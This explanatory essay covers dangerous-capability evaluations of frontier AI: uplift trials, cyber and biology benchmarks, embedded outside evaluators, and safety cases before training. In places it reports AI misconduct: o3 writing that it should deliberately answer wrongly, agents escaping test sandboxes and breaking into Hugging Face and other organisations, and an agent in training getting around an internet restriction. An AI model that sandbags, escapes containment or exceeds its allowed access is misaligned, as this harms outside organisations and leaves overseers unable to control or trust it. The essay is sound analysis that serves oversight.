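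The transcripts suggest that the models were also at fault. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined one task from Hong's trial. Participants first had to choose materials from a supplied list, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most appeared to have failed at the bench.

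But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had used the right materials and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent, about twice the rate from the original count. The models had often given bad advice on the kind of problem where people would expect them to be useful.

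Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it rests on better answers to old questions, which are a smaller test than a trial. The participants who got good advice still failed more often than they succeeded.

### Tests of newer models

So far no one has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial on paper that gave novices five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's new model or a competitor's, Kimi K3. Reflection scored the plans for 14 features that a workable plan should have. The company said that the result was not statistically significant and that its laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

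Reflection nonetheless concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors." The trial can't support that conclusion because it compared one model with another. At most, it could show that they were about equally helpful, and both might be much more helpful than the internet. With so few participants, the trial could also have missed a considerable difference between the models.

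Newer tests of models without human participants provide mixed evidence. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading agents match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. It also included a laboratory check of one task, in which a model's instructions to a robot worked. This is direct evidence that success on that task carries over to the laboratory, but the task leaves out the manual work that made Hong's trial hard for novices.

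In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) found much weaker performance. They gave agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The work is a company's own preprint, each agent had only one try per task, and a different next step might sometimes have been just as good as the laboratory's. Still, both benchmarks concern laboratory biology, and an agent can apparently be expert at one part of it and poor at another, so anyone claiming that a model has "expert-level biology skills" needs to specify which skills.

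Developers have started looking for proxies closer to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI said it did this because existing tests use images and charts selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results.

A test's result also depends on who uses the technology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong's trial tested the threat model of an unaided novice, so its result may not apply to a biology graduate.

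### Experienced programmers working on their own projects

Programming benchmarks have been more prominent than biology ones, and METR compared them with real work too. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Over the following months METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real jobs in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each job. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

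The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent interval, 2 to 39 percent). They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. So users' own reports were not a reliable way to check what the benchmark suggested.

The benchmark score and the trial result can both be right, because they measure different things. A model solves a SWE-bench problem if its code passes a set of automatic tests. METR's programmers had to produce work that met their project's standards, and they were already fast at it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and spent time reading and correcting the rest. Kirgis and colleagues cite a later finding that maintainers of such projects would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. The agents in that study had no chance to revise their code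 after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would, so the finding doesn't show that they were incapable of acceptable work.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and more people, and it published the results in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial now finished about 18 percent sooner with AI, though the interval ran from 38 percent sooner to 9 percent later. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent sooner, with an interval from 15 percent sooner to 9 percent later.

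METR considered these figures weak evidence, and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR decided to change the design. Trials of this kind become harder to run as a technology becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

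### A simulated attack on a company's network

A capture-the-flag challenge tests one or two hacking skills, while an attack on a company combines many over hours or days. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control. The institute estimated that these would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten tries, the first model to do so. In May it reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in six of ten tries and had completed a second simulation, of an industrial plant, in three of ten.

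Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from 7 to 65 percent, so the improvement between April and May could be partly luck. But one success is enough to show that the model can carry out such an attack at least sometimes. There is then no need to argue that separate skills would add up to an attack, as there is for simpler challenges under the inability template.

The institute's simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders and lacked security tools that real companies often have. The test also didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The result is still relevant to the many small networks that are poorly defended.

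This gap is easier to close than the one in biology. A simulated network runs real software, so an exploit that works there should also work on the same software elsewhere. Testers can also add the missing defences one at a time and see whether the model still succeeds. The institute planned to build defended networks for this purpose. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* makes a similar contrast between cyber attacks, which happen entirely online, and biological weapons, which need materials and physical work. Evidence has since come from real systems too, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's network in July 2026.

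### When the proxies no longer rule anything out

Once models pass an easy proxy test, testers can no longer use that test to rule out a capability, but the pass doesn't show that the models have it.

Biology benchmarks stopped helping to rule out risks around the beginning of 2025. METR says companies had been able to rely on models doing worse than experts, until models overtook the experts on most of the benchmarks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but some difficult ones still separate the best models from the rest. Recent gains are concentrated in these difficult tasks, which are also the ones that, in theory, are most closely connected with real risks.

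Companies can respond with a more realistic trial, but such a trial can take longer than the few days to few weeks a company usually has between finishing training and releasing a model. METR points out that four leading models came out while Hong's trial was running. It proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. It would apply this only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which excludes models that anyone can download.

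In the meantime, a company can treat the model as dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safety measures because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

OpenAI went through the same sequence with hacking in about seven months. In its reports on earlier models, it had described strong results on its cyber tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High level. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and was acting as a precaution. It issued its warning about Astra in August, and in September it decided to name Astra its first model at the Critical level.

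These announcements rest on different kinds of evidence, so they should not be read as a single rising trend. In February and August, OpenAI reported that it could no longer show that a capability was absent. The September announcement was the only one in which it said the capability was present. February 2026 is therefore when the tests could no longer exclude High cyber capability, not necessarily when the capability arrived. It could have arrived earlier, if elicitation had been poor, or some time later.

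Precautions have drawbacks even when no model turns out to be dangerous. METR notes that safeguards can lead models to refuse legitimate scientific questions. It still advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because they take months to develop and they improve with use.

### How developers justify their verdicts

Companies also release models that pass some of the tests but, in the companies' judgement, fall below a threshold. Critics have complained that the companies rarely explain how the results support that judgement. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of the company's biology tests, and OpenAI placed it below its High threshold without saying what result would have led to a different rating. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely get people through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. It reported multiple-choice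 results but no human scores to compare them with.

The complaint is about construct validity. A reader who sees a high score judged "below the threshold" must assume that the test measures something less than the dangerous capability. That may well be true, as Hong's trial showed for novices in mid-2025. But if high scores don't show danger, the company needs to explain why somewhat lower scores on the same tests would show safety.

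In the companies' defence, the best evidence takes months to collect, and a verdict based on many imperfect tests is hard to reduce to one pass mark. Publishing the exact tasks can also spoil a test for later models or show attackers what to practise. Companies can still explain their reasoning without giving away the tasks, as Anthropic did by dividing its 2026 risk report into numbered claims. A precautionary designation also answers the complaint, because a company that treats a model as dangerous has to show that its safeguards work instead of proving that the model isn't dangerous.

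### Measuring how alike two tasks are

Testers usually choose a proxy because experts think it resembles the dangerous task, but expert judgement about this can be poor. The designers of Hong's trial had expected novices to find growing cells difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the internet-only group managed it. Other tasks stopped most people and proved harder than the experts and the pilot tests had suggested.

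Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how closely a proxy task resembles the dangerous task it stands in for. Researchers would describe each task by a fixed set of features, which might include the number of steps, the manual skill required and how quickly a mistake becomes visible, and use these to calculate how far apart any two tasks are. They would then check whether people's results on the proxy predict their results on other safe tasks within a certain distance. A proxy could support conclusions about a dangerous task only if it passes this check and the dangerous task lies at a similar distance from it.

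The paper suggests, as an example, that a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on tasks the researchers did not use to fit the prediction, which means a correlation above 0.5. That is a low threshold for a decision about catastrophic harm, since up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained, but no one has run even this check on most proxies in use.

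The plan resembles Froude's use of small models to predict larger ones before he trusted them for a ship. Froude could then check his predictions by towing a real ship, the *Greyhound*, but nobody will run the dangerous task to see whether the prediction holds. Researchers would also have to decide which features to measure. If the dangerous task depends on a feature they left out, such as access to a rare material, two tasks could look similar and be very different in practice. The method adds a published list of features, so a critic can name a missing one and someone can test whether it matters.

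Vaccaro and colleagues also want to predict a new model's uplift by fitting a formula to earlier models' benchmark scores and measured uplifts, which would save months of work for each release. Only one large laboratory trial is available for the fit, and its participants could switch freely between models, so it didn't measure each model's uplift separately. METR's twice-yearly trials would slowly supply the data if they did.

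### Reading the record of each run

A remedy that takes less work is to examine how a model passed. An agent's run leaves a record of its instructions, its commands, the replies it received and often its written reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should study these records systematically instead of reporting only the pass rate, because the same score can come from skill, a shortcut or a faulty task.

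They tried this on the airline section of τ-Bench, which tests how agents deal with simulated customers. One measure is how often an agent gets the same task right five times in a row. The records showed that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the leading agents look nearly 50 percent worse on that measure than they were. The records also revealed faults in the agents' behaviour that the scores had hidden and that would probably cause serious failures with real customers, which lowered confidence in using the agents.

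Rodriguez and colleagues used the same approach on people by comparing the transcripts and notebooks from Hong's trial with its official outcomes. They found that bad advice had caused many of the failures, without having to repeat the eight weeks of laboratory work.

Evaluators can also use records to catch a model that fails on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 wrote that it should deliberately answer some questions wrongly, because performing too well would count against it. But a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Agents can also take thousands of steps, so evaluators often need another model to search the record, and that model makes mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want evaluators to decide beforehand what they are looking for. If it is something rare and serious, such as an agent deleting a database, the search should flag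 too many runs rather than too few, since a person can check the handful of suspicious ones.

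## When the attempt is costly, closed to outsiders or dangerous

An AI model's developer usually holds the records that show how the model passed a test. If people can settle a claim about a future model only by building it, the developer will have nearly all the evidence, because hardly anyone else can build one. Physicists who doubted that Weber had detected gravitational waves built their own detectors, and engineers in several countries checked Froude's method in their own towing tanks, but outsiders can't check a leading AI model by training another one.

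Most outsiders can't afford to check what a leading AI model can do by building one themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and leading models since then have used much more computing power. Even outsiders with enough money couldn't reproduce the same model, because developers keep their training data and many of their methods secret. They would end up with a different model, and its successes and failures would be weak evidence about the original. An independent check therefore has to test the developer's own model, on terms the developer sets.

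How much access a check requires depends on the claim. An outsider with the model, good tools and enough computing time can test whether the model can finish a particular three-week project. But to find out whether AI is speeding up a company's research, they need to see how the staff work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal this and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. That is probably right, but it means the company making the claim also holds the evidence for it.

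### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured about themselves

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to study and which results to pursue.

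By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But an agent can run for hours without achieving anything. To measure success, OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once.

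OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so these interventions don't refute the claim, but they make it hard to tell how much the agent contributed to each success. The definition also includes tasks that take a few days, which would probably need more help. The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate could rise just because they were learning which ones suit agents. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and said that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't keep up with them.

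Anthropic published a different measure, its R&D Automation Index, on September 17. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means level AL4, at which the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1 percent in March. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked fully on its own.

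The 26 percent figure depends on how Anthropic divides its research into tasks and how much weight it gives each one. Agents may also do work that nobody would have bothered with before, which would raise their share without replacing any human labour. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic measured a share of work and OpenAI counted successes.

Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, which is better than asking staff how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, cites research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. In METR's own trial, programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research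 substantially before automating all of it.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without relying on a developer's records. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

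They did this with two papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and did all the engineering except for one software fault that the researchers had to fix. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

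The run records help explain the scores. The agents started with ideas that the authors found reasonable, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims, and neither started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

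By the formula used for the O-ring trials, two rejections are consistent with a success rate as high as 78 percent. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, they would still get two rejections in a row one time in four, compared with one time in a hundred if they could do it nine times in ten. The scores alone therefore count against the claim that these agents could do such research reliably, but not the claim that they could do it sometimes.

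The result is stronger than that arithmetic suggests. Neither paper came close to acceptance, and the same faults appeared in both runs. Most of those faults appeared again in another run on one of the questions, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, so the earlier agents' low spending can't have been the only problem.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement, and they acknowledged that this could have affected the design. They published the reviews and most of the materials so that others could check the work. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the abilities of Claude Fable 5 in advanced AI research. Outsiders who depend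 on a public version may therefore be testing a weaker model than the developer's staff use.

The rejections don't contradict OpenAI's or Anthropic's claims. OpenAI claimed success at well-defined tasks with a person directing, whereas Kirgis and colleagues gave agents an open question and almost no direction. The engineering results support the more modest parts of the companies' claims. To check the research intern, outsiders would need a new set of well-defined tasks, each a few days long, chosen by someone other than OpenAI. They would then record how often the agents succeeded and how much help the agents needed.

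### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could in principle read the records behind a company's claims about itself.

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had written that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential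 information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, a part of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture already had a business partnership with Anthropic, and Anthropic was going to pay for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they have other significant business. By mid-October Anthropic had also given employee-level access to six people from METR. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on developers for access and free use of their models. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said that six people could not audit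 a company that size because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations. Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

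These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic used Slack to build its automation index, so outsiders on OpenAI's terms couldn't repeat that kind of measurement.

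Evaluators may also find it hard to use what employees tell them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's rule that it can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI declines. OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

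This is still more than outsiders had before. Three researchers from METR and another non-profit had six days on site when they investigated an OpenAI security incident in the summer, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. But OpenAI's first assessments cover its models' behaviour and its safeguards, and are not designed to check whether it has an automated research intern, so that claim still rests on the company's own figures.

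### The Nth Country Experiment

Access doesn't help when the attempt itself would do harm. In the 1960s American officials worried about how many more countries could acquire nuclear weapons. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether newcomers could design a bomb using only published information. It hired two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons work.

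Where a real country would have run an experiment, the newcomers described it on paper, and the laboratory's experts worked out what the result would have been. By 1967 the newcomers had a complete design. Nobody built it, but the experts judged that it would probably have worked.

The project could stop at the design because American scientists had already exploded hundreds of nuclear devices and could judge another on paper with some confidence. Because of those earlier tests, nobody had to build this one, much as later shipbuilders didn't have to tow full-sized ships after the *Greyhound* trial.

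The result shows that secrecy about design was not enough to stop a few well-trained physicists, which is a strong reason to guard the nuclear material instead. It doesn't show that a new country could produce that material or manufacture the device, and one team's result can't establish a success rate. The exercise was easier than a real program because the experts' answers saved the newcomers a great deal of laboratory work, but it was also harder because a government would have put far more people on the job.

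### The dispute over bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it by 2011, but it rarely spread between people. Some virologists suspected it would never spread easily, since it had circulated for years without starting to. Nobody could tell from the virus's genes whether they were right. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, tested whether a form of the virus could pass through the air between mammals, and each produced one that spread between ferrets.

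In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the scientists and the journals to leave the methods out of the published papers. The next month leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. After seeing revised versions, the board voted in March 2012 to let both papers appear in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

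Supporters argued that only the attempt could have settled the matter. If the virus could acquire this ability in a laboratory, it might do so in the wild, and governments had more reason to control outbreaks in poultry and prepare vaccines. People monitoring the virus would also know which genetic changes to look for.

Critics replied that the scientists had created the danger they were warning about. An accident could start a pandemic, and the published methods might help someone start one deliberately. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might take a different route in nature and few countries examined samples quickly enough to act on a warning. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to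 10 percent chance of causing one. Fouchier answered that his laboratory's precautions made the true risk far smaller. Both estimates were projections from records of accidents in other laboratories with other viruses.

The supporters were right that a single success would answer the question about possibility, and that calculations could not. But the experiment used ferrets as a proxy for people, so it didn't show that the virus would spread between humans. It also didn't show how likely the virus was to change on its own. The value of the answer also depended on what governments would have done without it. A government already preparing for an H5N1 pandemic had little to learn from the result, while one that would have ignored the threat without proof might have gained a lot if it then acted.

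### AI tests that reached real organisations

Dangerous-capability evaluations are supposed to avoid this problem by using a practice network instead of a real one, but in 2026 some of them failed to avoid it. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off, and had entered the systems of outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

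The break-ins showed what the models could do to some real systems, but the organisations that owned those systems had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

A failure is more informative when the model has strong tools, can try repeatedly and rarely refuses, but these conditions also make the model more dangerous if it gets out. Testers can reduce the risk by cutting the model off from the internet or watching it more closely, but a model may fail because it lacks tools that an attacker would give it.

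OpenAI responded on July 20 by shutting down the service that ran its training environments, which it then restored with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

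Restricting the most dangerous attempts can leave the total amount of AI research almost unchanged. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities, and over the next week the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59 percent. According to OpenAI, increased work on other models made up about 85 percent of the drop. This shift may be safer if the other models are weaker.

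### A safety case before training

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that a safety case should come before further frontier training, meaning the training of models more capable than today's best. *Safety cases for frontier AI* had already argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release, and it counted training as part of development.

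The case is much harder to write before training than before release, because the company can't yet test the model. It has only forecasts from earlier models and evidence of whether those models have precursor capabilities. Neither has a good enough track record to show that a particular danger won't appear.

British nuclear regulators expect a safety case before anyone builds a reactor and further ones before it operates. A reactor's designers can calculate much of its behaviour from known physics and test its parts separately. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate what a model will be able to do, so their safety case would have to rely more on safeguards around the model, such as barriers that keep it off the internet and systems that monitor its actions.

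This kind of argument is meant to show that the model can't cause serious harm during training, even if it turns out to be very capable. Developers can collect evidence in advance by asking people and existing models to try to defeat the safeguards. METR has already run such exercises on monitoring systems at both companies. But if today's best model can't escape, the next one still might, by finding a hole that the others missed. In 2026, even existing models got out of tests that their developers believed were closed.

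Developers could instead make a case for one short stretch of training at a time, testing the model after each stretch and continuing only if the results supported another. Each prediction would then be about a model only slightly more capable than the one they had just tested. This works if dangerous abilities grow gradually enough for tests to catch them, and if the model can do no serious harm between tests. Developers would also have to stop when a result was bad, even after spending a great deal of money.

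How strict the requirement would be depends on what counts as enough evidence. If only the full attempt can reveal a model's abilities, no safety case written beforehand can rule out dangerous abilities. Regulators who demanded that it do so would in effect ban the training, which some people would welcome. If they instead accepted good containment and frequent tests, training could continue with some risk remaining. Either way, someone has to judge the safety case. A judge outside the company would need to see the training plans, the earlier test records and the safeguards, which is more access than OpenAI has yet given any of its assessors.
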